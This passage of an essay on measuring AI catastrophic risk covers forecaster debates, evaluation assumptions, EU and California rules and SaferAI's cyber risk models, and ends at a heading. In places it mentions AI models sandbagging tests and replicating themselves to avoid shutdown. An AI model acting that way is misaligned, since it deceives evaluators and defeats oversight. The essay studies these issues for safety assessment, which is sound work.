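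The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

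| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The concerned participants' median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One gave no reason, and one had shifted some probability from extinction to a takeover that leaves people alive. Only the sixth gave what looks like an argument, about how often the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of other species. Among the sceptics,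 five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

The study also had no comparison group of similar people who did not debate. When researchers pick people for their extreme estimates, some will give less extreme ones when asked again, even without a debate. The effect of the debate could therefore be smaller than the change in the medians.

Rosenberg and colleagues checked whether the two groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written. Both groups reported, for example, that sceptics think killing everyone would be very hard and that many separate things would have to go wrong. The researchers acknowledge that people can summarise an argument without appreciating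 why others find it convincing, but misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of a gap this large.

Scholars in other fields do not often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% that no one had, and 41% that it was complicated.

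This study is the closest thing to a test of the recalibration stage in the PRA for AI framework. The framework takes the highest remaining estimate, so these 22 people would report 55%, more than 450 times the sceptics' median, unless they could agree that 55% was unreasonable, and eight weeks of discussion had not produced that kind of agreement.

### How to measure a crux

The researchers also looked for cruxes, which they defined as questions whose answers would change people's minds. They wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030, and together with the participants they thought of about 250. The participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes, and about an hour on each of four questions.

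For each crux, a participant estimated the chance that the event would happen (C) and the chance of an existential catastrophe (U) if it did. The researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, because the two conditional figures, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to the participant's overall estimate. They then calculated the value of information:

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

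D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, is the average improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score from using p instead of q, if p is correct. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. The crux is whether AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, which she thinks has a 35% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base ten, D is 0.00797 for the first outcome and 0.00266 for the second, so resolving the crux is worth 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045 on average. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the crux gives Alice about 2%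 of that information.

Real participants' best cruxes were a little more informative than Alice's. For the median participant, the most informative question was worth 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

### How much of the gap a crux would close

A crux can be informative to both sides without bringing them together, so the researchers used a second measure for pairs of people. The question that did best on it concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael gave these figures:

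| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the two probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which comes to 22.2%. The expected gap afterwards is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The answer to the best crux in the study would thus be expected to remove about one point of a 22.7-point disagreement. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35%, or 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then apply the percentage to the gap in points. The plain calculation gives a little under 5%.)

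Blake's and Yael's estimates are expected to converge because evaluators will probably not find the abilities, and Yael's estimate would then fall toward Blake's. If evaluators did find them, the gap would grow, because Yael's estimate would rise by nearly eight points and Blake's would hardly move.

A consistent forecaster cannot expect the answer to a crux to lower their own estimate. Yael's two conditional figures, for example, average to 22.9% when weighted by her own 31.5% probability for the crux. The calculation shows convergence only because the combined figure of 22.2% gives more weight than she does to the reassuring outcome. If two consistent forecasters agree on how likely a crux is, they can never expect its answer to bring them closer in percentage points. A good crux is therefore an event to which two people assign different probabilities but which they would interpret in the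 same way. The low scores suggest that little of this dispute concerned what would happen by 2030, at least among the events that anyone thought to ask about.

The participants often interpreted the same event differently. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. The participants therefore had no agreed link, of the kind Cronbach and Meehl required, between the risk and one of the most discussed indicators of AI progress.

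They also disagreed about whom to trust. The concerned group's most informative crux for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. That would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 6%, but it would not change the median sceptic's. The sceptics' most informative crux was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Both groups presumably assumed that people they trust would change their minds only for good reasons. An outside review by one group's preferred experts would therefore do little to persuade the other group.

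### How stable conditional estimates are

All these calculations rely on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened. One question described two AI disasters by 2030, the first causing at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage and the second at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion. Concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The first figure is higher than their estimate without the disasters, and the second is lower. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median may not mean much.

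Concerned participants had also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them then lowered their estimates during the study because of the attention AI was getting from policymakers and the public.

The 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* used conditional estimates that are easier to check. Researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Testing then found that a model had already matched the team, sooner than the experts had expected.

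The method separates how soon an ability will arrive from how much danger it will bring. The experts were wrong about the timing, but they had already written down how much danger they expected, so a reader could update the risk estimate without assembling the panel again. The written record also made it harder for anyone to decide afterwards that the test had never mattered. The early result could not check the 1.5% estimate, which remains a judgement about an event that has not happened.

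### Which group was right about AI progress

Outcomes are now available for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
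|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of these results favours the experts by between two and four to one. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

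The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. Specialists may expect their own technology to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

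Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A few dozen questions measure skill only roughly, which would hide a weak relationship. A larger set of questions will resolve in 2030. For now, neither group can cite its record as evidence for its estimate of extinction risk. The Reactor Safety Study's correct predictions about meters and switches were weak evidence for a similar reason.

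### Why the disagreement lasts

According to Aumann's theorem, as summarised in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, rational people who share the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions must reach the same probability. The participants in the adversarial collaboration knew each other's estimates and most of each other's arguments. So if they were reasoning well, they probably had different prior beliefs before considering the evidence about AI in particular.

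The participants' written arguments support this. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future usually fail, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. The two groups also disagreed about which outcome needed more conditions, much as Soares and Carlsmith had. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

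The gap also depends partly on what "AI risk" covers. The researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes human life very bad.

| | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | about 170 |
| Any of the broader outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the broader outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

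Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that even a 1% risk was a high risk, so the top row alone would wrongly suggest that only one group feared AI. Much of the dispute is about speed, since the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought its emphasis on extinction might be misleading, because he shared the concerned group's general outlook but considered extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes.

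Changing the definition does not remove all of the disagreement. When participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were 1% and 32%.

These causes affect validity differently. If two groups are estimating different constructs, both can be right, and the remedy is to specify the outcome and the period. If they have different priors, at most one of the estimates can be close to the truth, and a reader has no neutral way to tell which. The estimate then depends heavily on who made it, which is construct-irrelevant variance. On Borsboom and colleagues' account, though, one group might still be measuring the risk well, even if nobody can yet show which.

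### Where feedback does improve accuracy

Structured feedback has a better record on questions with known answers. In experiments at the RAND Corporation in the 1960s, Norman Dalkey asked students questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. Anonymous feedback between rounds improved the group's estimates more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them worse. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of later experiments found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 of 16 comparisons, less accurate in two and about as accurate in two.

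The usual explanation is that people who know something about a question keep their answers, while people who are guessing move towards the group. This requires people who know more to also be more confident. People learn how much to trust their estimates of populations or dates because they often find out whether they were right, but nobody has had such feedback on human extinction. Participants on both sides of the adversarial collaboration also kept their views, so their firmness cannot have been a reliable sign of knowledge.

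The persuasion tournament gives some support for combining estimates, as distinct from discussing them. On the resolved questions, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But averaging works by cancelling errors in different directions. The median of the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration would fall between the two groups, somewhere from 2% to 2.4%, a figure hardly any of them believed.

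Forecasters have converged on a question about AI when they had new data to discuss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants predicted the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. After they saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell into a notably narrower range. They received the results and forecasts together, so it is unclear which narrowed the range. Only the later record of outbreaks could show whether the narrower range is more accurate.

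## The proposal to make developers declare and justify assumptions

The forecasters in these studies agreed to explain their reasoning. A developer assessing its own AI system has more to lose by pointing out weaknesses. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that regulation should require developers to disclose them. Their proposal covers regulation that relies on AI evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things. Developers would have to publish the assumptions behind these tests, defend them to outside experts, and stop development if the defence was inadequate.

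Such tests usually give a pass or fail result rather than a probability. But assessors also use the scores as key risk indicators, so risk estimates based on those scores depend on the same assumptions.

### What a reassuring test result takes for granted

Evaluators first list the ways a model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, the developer concludes that the model is unlikely to be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions behind this conclusion.

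The assumption of comprehensive threat modelling is that evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. For misuse, a developer could justify this by showing that its evaluators and outside specialists can find every route an attacker could find, which is hard when the attacker may be a government. If the assumption is false, a model can pass every test and still be dangerous in a way nobody tested.

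Proxy task validity requires that anyone who can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy task. If every attack on a power grid involved exploiting a certain kind of software flaw, a model that could not exploit such flaws could not carry out the attack. But if tricking an employee into revealing a password also works, failing the proxy is much weaker evidence that the model could not attack the grid. To justify this assumption, evaluators need to understand the threat as well as the attackers do.

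Adequate elicitation means that evaluators have brought out the model's abilities with good prompts, tools and further training. Otherwise, they will conclude that the model lacks abilities it has. For misuse risks, evaluators only have to elicit abilities as well as attackers would. A developer could help by letting evaluators fine-tune a version without safety training, while giving the public only a monitored interface.

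All three assumptions are harder to justify for harm that an AI system might cause on its own. The system might find routes to harm that humans have missed, or succeed in ways that don't need the proxy skills. It might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators would have to draw out nearly everything the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could show that they had.

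To assess future models, developers look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a model can probably write simple programs before it can hide a back door in complicated ones. This approach requires seven more assumptions.

| Assumption about future models | What would justify it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered all the relevant threats | A full map of possible threats, or a strong argument that new models cannot exploit unexpected ones | A new model can cause harm in a way nobody tests |
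| The proxy tasks measure the precursors | Evidence that a model with the precursor could not fail the task | Evaluators miss a precursor that is already there |
| Dangerous abilities require the precursors | Knowledge of the order in which abilities arise | The danger arrives without the expected warning |
| Evaluators elicit the precursors fully | Evidence that better tools or training would not reveal more | Evaluators miss a precursor that is already there |
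| The danger takes much more computing power than the precursor | A way to predict the gap | Both abilities appear between two tests |
| Evaluators track everything that improves models | Honest reports from developers on data, design and training as well as computing power | Forecasts leave out some of the improvement |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | A record of successful forecasts | Precautions come too late |

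Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators may be able to track what improves models, but that nobody can yet justify assumptions about the order in which abilities appear or the gap between them. Suppose a developer runs tests each time it has quadrupled its computing power, at 1, 4 and 16 units. If a precursor ability appears at 5 units and the dangerous ability at 15, the second test finds neither and the third finds both. If dangerous abilities always require three times as much computing power as their precursors, and precursors are equally likely to appear anywhere on a logarithmic scale, about a fifth of dangerous abilities will appear before any test has found the precursor. Testing after every doubling would find the precursor first, but the developer could justify relying on that schedule only if it knew how large the gap was.

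### From a low score to "low risk"

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a real example of a misleading score. The CyberSecEval 2 benchmark tested whether models could exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker overwrite parts of a computer's memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. A developer could have cited this score as evidence that the model posed little risk to a power grid.

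| Claim | What it assumes, given the claim above it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws in the test | The scoring was correct |
| Attackers could not get it to exploit many more | The evaluators elicited its abilities at least as well as attackers would |
| It could not help anyone break into the grid's computers | A break-in requires exploiting flaws of this kind |
| It poses a low risk to the grid | There is no other way it could help cause a blackout |

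The argument fails at the inference from the score to what attackers could do. Project Naptime, run by security researchers at Google, gave the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, better scaffolding (the software and tools around it). The model then exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original 5% reflected the evaluators' software as well as the model, and the software's effect on the score is construct-irrelevant variance.

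If a step in the reasoning from a low score to low risk fails, the score is no longer a good reason to think the risk is low, though the failure doesn't show that the risk is high. Critics would have known where to look if the developers had written down their assumption that the scaffolding was good enough, although the Google researchers evidently managed without this because the benchmark was public.

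### When development would have to stop

Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could halt development, and some deployments, if evaluations show that a system is too likely to be dangerous, or that future systems will be dangerous before adequate security is ready. Regulators could do the same if a developer provided no list of assumptions or if reviewers found its justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions should hold with "very high probability". Developers who cannot justify the assumptions should still run the evaluations, but should not use the results to argue that a system is safe.

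The proposal reverses the burden of proof, because developers can normally continue unless a test reveals a danger. Barnett and Thiergart describe it as a practical way to increase transparency, but they say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would presumably have to stop work on the most advanced models, unless developers had evidence of safety that did not depend on these tests.

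A quantitative assessment could give an assumption a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If evaluators would detect the ability 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would detect it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%. A regulator could then decide how much remaining risk to accept, and critics could argue about the detection rate. Researchers can partly measure that rate by training a model to hide a known skill and seeing whether evaluators recover it. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that guidance on how to use evaluation results in risk models is still scarce.

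### The Validity Case

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes a similar proposal with more gradual consequences. It concerns AI systems that institutions use to make claims about people, such as job applicants and patients, rather than catastrophic risks. The institution would prepare a Validity Case, which sets out the evidence for each important claim. The institution would have to substantiate the claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence allows, and give people an effective way to challenge it and have mistakes corrected.

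In one example, an employer uses a model that accurately predicts which employees will stay for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence and want to reject low-scoring applicants automatically. An assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions or better offers. Before rejecting applicants automatically, the employer would need evidence that the model works for all applicants, not just those it hired in the past, and that the policy improves recruitment.

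The institution's response depends on what is wrong. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak, it must find more evidence, narrow the use or stop relying on the claim. If the evidence supports only a limited use, the institution may use the claim only in that way. If an important assumption proves false, it must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. A regulator of advanced AI could apply the same scale, for instance by letting a developer release a model to vetted users when the evidence does not support a general release.

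Mukundan and colleagues also explain why more testing of the same kind may not help. If two explanations predict the same observations, no number of those observations can show which is right. A low score might mean that a model lacks an ability, that the evaluators used poor tools or that the model was sandbagging. A thousand similar questions would not distinguish between these explanations, but fine-tuning the model or changing its scaffolding might.

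The duty to allow challenge is harder to apply to catastrophic risk. A rejected job applicant can provide evidence about their own case, and the employer can reverse its decision. Before a disaster happens, nobody has comparable evidence from their own case, and correcting the assessment afterwards would be too late. Independent experts would have to challenge the assessment in advance, with access to the evidence behind it.

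Mukundan and colleagues warn that "a completed template alone provides no assurance". They want researchers to test whether assessors using the Validity Case reach consistent conclusions and whether it improves decisions. They do not count extra documentation as evidence of either.

### What the EU Code and California's law require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in full in the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits providers to sending the EU's AI Office a report on each model.

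| What the Code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Risk modelling with at least state-of-the-art methods | Which methods qualify |
| An estimate of the probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers, since a score such as "moderate" is acceptable |
| Assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems | Whether to declare other assumptions, such as how the steps in a risk pathway depend on one another |
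| Forecasts of when a model will reach a higher risk tier, with the assumptions behind them | How to check the forecasts |
| A safety margin for uncertainty and error | How large the margin should be |
| The foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would fail | How thoroughly to search for such conditions |

The last requirement comes closest to what Barnett and Thiergart want. A provider might write that its case depends on nobody being able to fine-tune the model, and it would have to update the report if that changed. The Code also requires evaluators to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and requires test results to be a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test. But it does not require providers to argue that a model which fails the test could not succeed at the dangerous task.

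Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. They do not have to approve the assumptions in the risk model. The provider itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, and can go ahead only if it is. The AI Office gets the report, redacted only for national security, and the public gets at most a summary.

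California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, is less specific about how to assess risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, catastrophic risk means a model's potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage, for example by enabling someone to make weapons. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities. The law does not prescribe a method of estimating risk or require a list of assumptions.

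Earlier drafts of the bill required more than the final law. One version, recorded in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year. The final law doesn't require this audit, which in any case would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols, not whether the protocols rested on sound assumptions. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but these summaries are exempt from the public records law, so outside critics may never see them.

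### Whether a written list would change anything

Developers might write down their assumptions without changing how they assess risk. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 94% included an acknowledgement of uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. Only 34% specified which risks they did not cover, and 79% still relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates.

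Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, a developer's list of assumptions can stop a project, so the developer is unlikely to treat it as paperwork. But the threat of a halt also gives the developer a reason to word its assumptions vaguely or to declare only the ones it can defend. Outside review can counter this only if the reviewers are independent and can see the underlying evidence.

A regulator could limit the developer's control over the list of assumptions by requiring an answer to every item on a standard list. But whoever writes the standard list could also leave out assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart's own list, which they call non-exhaustive, omits the important assumption that the model is secure against theft. Their justification for adequate elicitation depends on attackers having less access to the model than evaluators do, which stops being true if someone steals the model.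 They spell out this dependence in their companion paper.

Their list also leaves out how often people attempt something harmful, because it concerns abilities and not the whole risk. Yu and colleagues show how much this can matter. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of sexual ones in a benchmark, so its failure rate was about seven times as high for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, sexual requests were also over 100 times as common. Multiplying failure rate by frequency gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 900 for sexual content. (The published table gives 120 for sexual content, apparently because two results are in the wrong rows.)

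A standard list can also make an assessment look complete when it isn't. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* repeats a similar warning about taxonomies of AI risks.

Developers cannot declare an assumption that nobody has noticed. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks tested known risks with predetermined triggers, while only two looked for entirely unforeseen risks. The best reply to this objection is that developers would have to justify their claim to have considered every relevant threat, and reviewers can find that justification weak without knowing which threat is missing. In the grid example, reviewers could ask who searched for pathways, how they searched and whether a separate team found the same ones. The answers might reveal a poor search even if no reviewer had thought of theft.

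But an unknown threat is possible for any model. Very strict reviewers would reject every developer's claim and very lenient ones would accept them all, and neither verdict would help a regulator tell a dangerous model from a safer one. Reviewers would need a standard in between, such as the reasonable assurance that the Lewis group asked for. The EU Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which could reveal some of the missing threats before release.

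## SaferAI's cyber risk models and their expert panels

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify the step from a test score to a claim about danger. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has tried to quantify that step for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. The team hopes that specific numbers will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". It has put some of its questions to a panel of cybersecurity experts, and many more to experts simulated by a language model.

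### Scenarios and a baseline without AI

The method has six steps. Assessors choose scenarios, divide each into risk factors, and estimate those factors for a world without AI. They then choose indicators of what an AI system can do, ask experts how each factor would change at different levels of ability, and combine the answers into an estimate of total risk.

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's lists of each allowed 560 combinations, which the team cut to nine with advice from four cybersecurity experts. The team favoured attacks that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. The nine scenarios range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a government agency stealing aircraft designs.

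This selection favours attacks that have been attempted before. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the bias but think that entirely new kinds of attack make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The method would also work poorly for new kinds of attack, because an attack that nobody has attempted has a baseline of zero, which gives experts nothing to scale up.

Every scenario uses the same formula:

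expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The table works through it with invented numbers.

| Risk factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
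| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $32.4 million | 3.24 |

SaferAI calls the increase due to AI "uplift". No factor here rises by more than half, yet the total more than triples. Because the formula multiplies the factors, logarithms can be used to divide the increase among them. The number of groups and the chance of success each contribute about 34%, and attempts and damage each contribute about 16%. A defender could use this breakdown to decide what to work on first.

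The probability of success is itself the product of the chances of success at each step of the attack. SaferAI takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives, and generally includes a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. If the example has three steps, with chances of 40%, 25% and 20% once the earlier steps have succeeded, the probability of success is 2%. If AI raises the first chance to 50% and the second to 30%, the probability rises to 3%.

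For the baseline, the team used incident data, police and government reports, and case studies. These sources are incomplete, since attackers rarely publicise their failures and companies often hide successful attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber panels can draw on decades of incident records, whereas panels on biological weapons must reason mostly about attacks that have never happened.

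Each baseline model had one expert reviewer. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. Few assessors test their reviewers this way, and the result is encouraging, but Murray and colleagues overstate it when they say it demonstrates that the process works. A reviewer who catches only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. The test also used wrong numbers, which are easier to spot than missing steps.

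### From a benchmark score to an estimate

SaferAI considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks as key risk indicators and kept Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Both had clear scoring, and in 2025 the best AI systems were still far from solving every task.

The team selected five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, it asked experts to imagine that attackers have an AI system that can reliably solve that task and anything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimated how many groups would attack and how likely they would be to succeed at a given step. These estimates link each level of ability to a value for each factor, so once a new AI system has a benchmark score, anyone can look up the corresponding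 risk without assembling the panel again.

Experts answer these questions under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi method. They first work alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess for each question. They then say how confident they are that the true value lies in that range, and write down their reasons. Experts choose their own range before assigning a confidence to it because this tends to reduce overconfidence.

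The experts then discuss their estimates and reasons in an online meeting led by superforecasters. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, and the assessors combine these with equal weight. The experts don't have to agree, but the feedback they get in the meeting is not anonymous, unlike in the original Delphi method.

### Combining the answers

SaferAI combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and the arrows show which quantities depend on which. Arrows run from the benchmark scores to the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do. Those factors feed into the total. When a user changes a score, everything that depends on it is updated.

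Each node holds a range of values. Suppose an expert thinks a step most likely succeeds 30% of the time and is 80% confident that the true figure lies between 20% and 45%. The software looks for a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, that peaks near 30% and has about 80% of its area between 20% and 45%. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, it uses a related curve called a PERT distribution, whose mean is:

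(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the multiplication many times. On each run it picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and calculates the total damage. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

Using one expert's estimates throughout each run affects the result. Suppose one of two experts expects AI to double all four factors and the other expects no change. Their totals are 16 times the baseline and the baseline itself, so the mean is 8.5 times the baseline. If the simulation instead chose an expert at random for each factor, the mean would fall to about 5.1 times, and most runs would mix two incompatible views of what AI can do.

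The network also makes some omissions visible. Where attackers have alternative routes, a Bayesian network normally includes a small "leak" probability that they succeed by a route nobody has modelled. If two independent routes work 20% and 10% of the time, at least one works 28% of the time, and a 5% leak would raise that to about 32%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, so any route they overlooked, like theft in the grid example, adds nothing to the estimate or its stated uncertainty.

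### Whether to divide the risk at all

The network also omits some dependencies. In the worked example, AI raises the expected damage per attempt by 80%. If attackers' profits rise proportionally, more groups should start attacking, but the network has no arrow from profit to the number of groups, so experts can account for this effect only in their own reasoning.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's own account of the work, thought this was a reason to ask experts directly for the total annual damage. Attacks might multiply if they became very profitable, and defenders would spend more as losses mounted. An expert who estimates the total can take both into account. The commenter also distrusted agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, the commenter argued, they must disagree with how SaferAI combines the steps,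 and that disagreement doesn't show up in the model.

SaferAI replied that experts found narrow questions easier, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. Breaking the risk into parts also shows where it comes from, which a single total cannot do. But the team conceded that it did not know whether the advantage of narrow questions remained once the answers were combined. It would like to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to check the narrow ones, but has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts. The exchange changed no estimates, but it led to a proposal for an experiment that could settle part of the dispute.

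### What nine experts estimated

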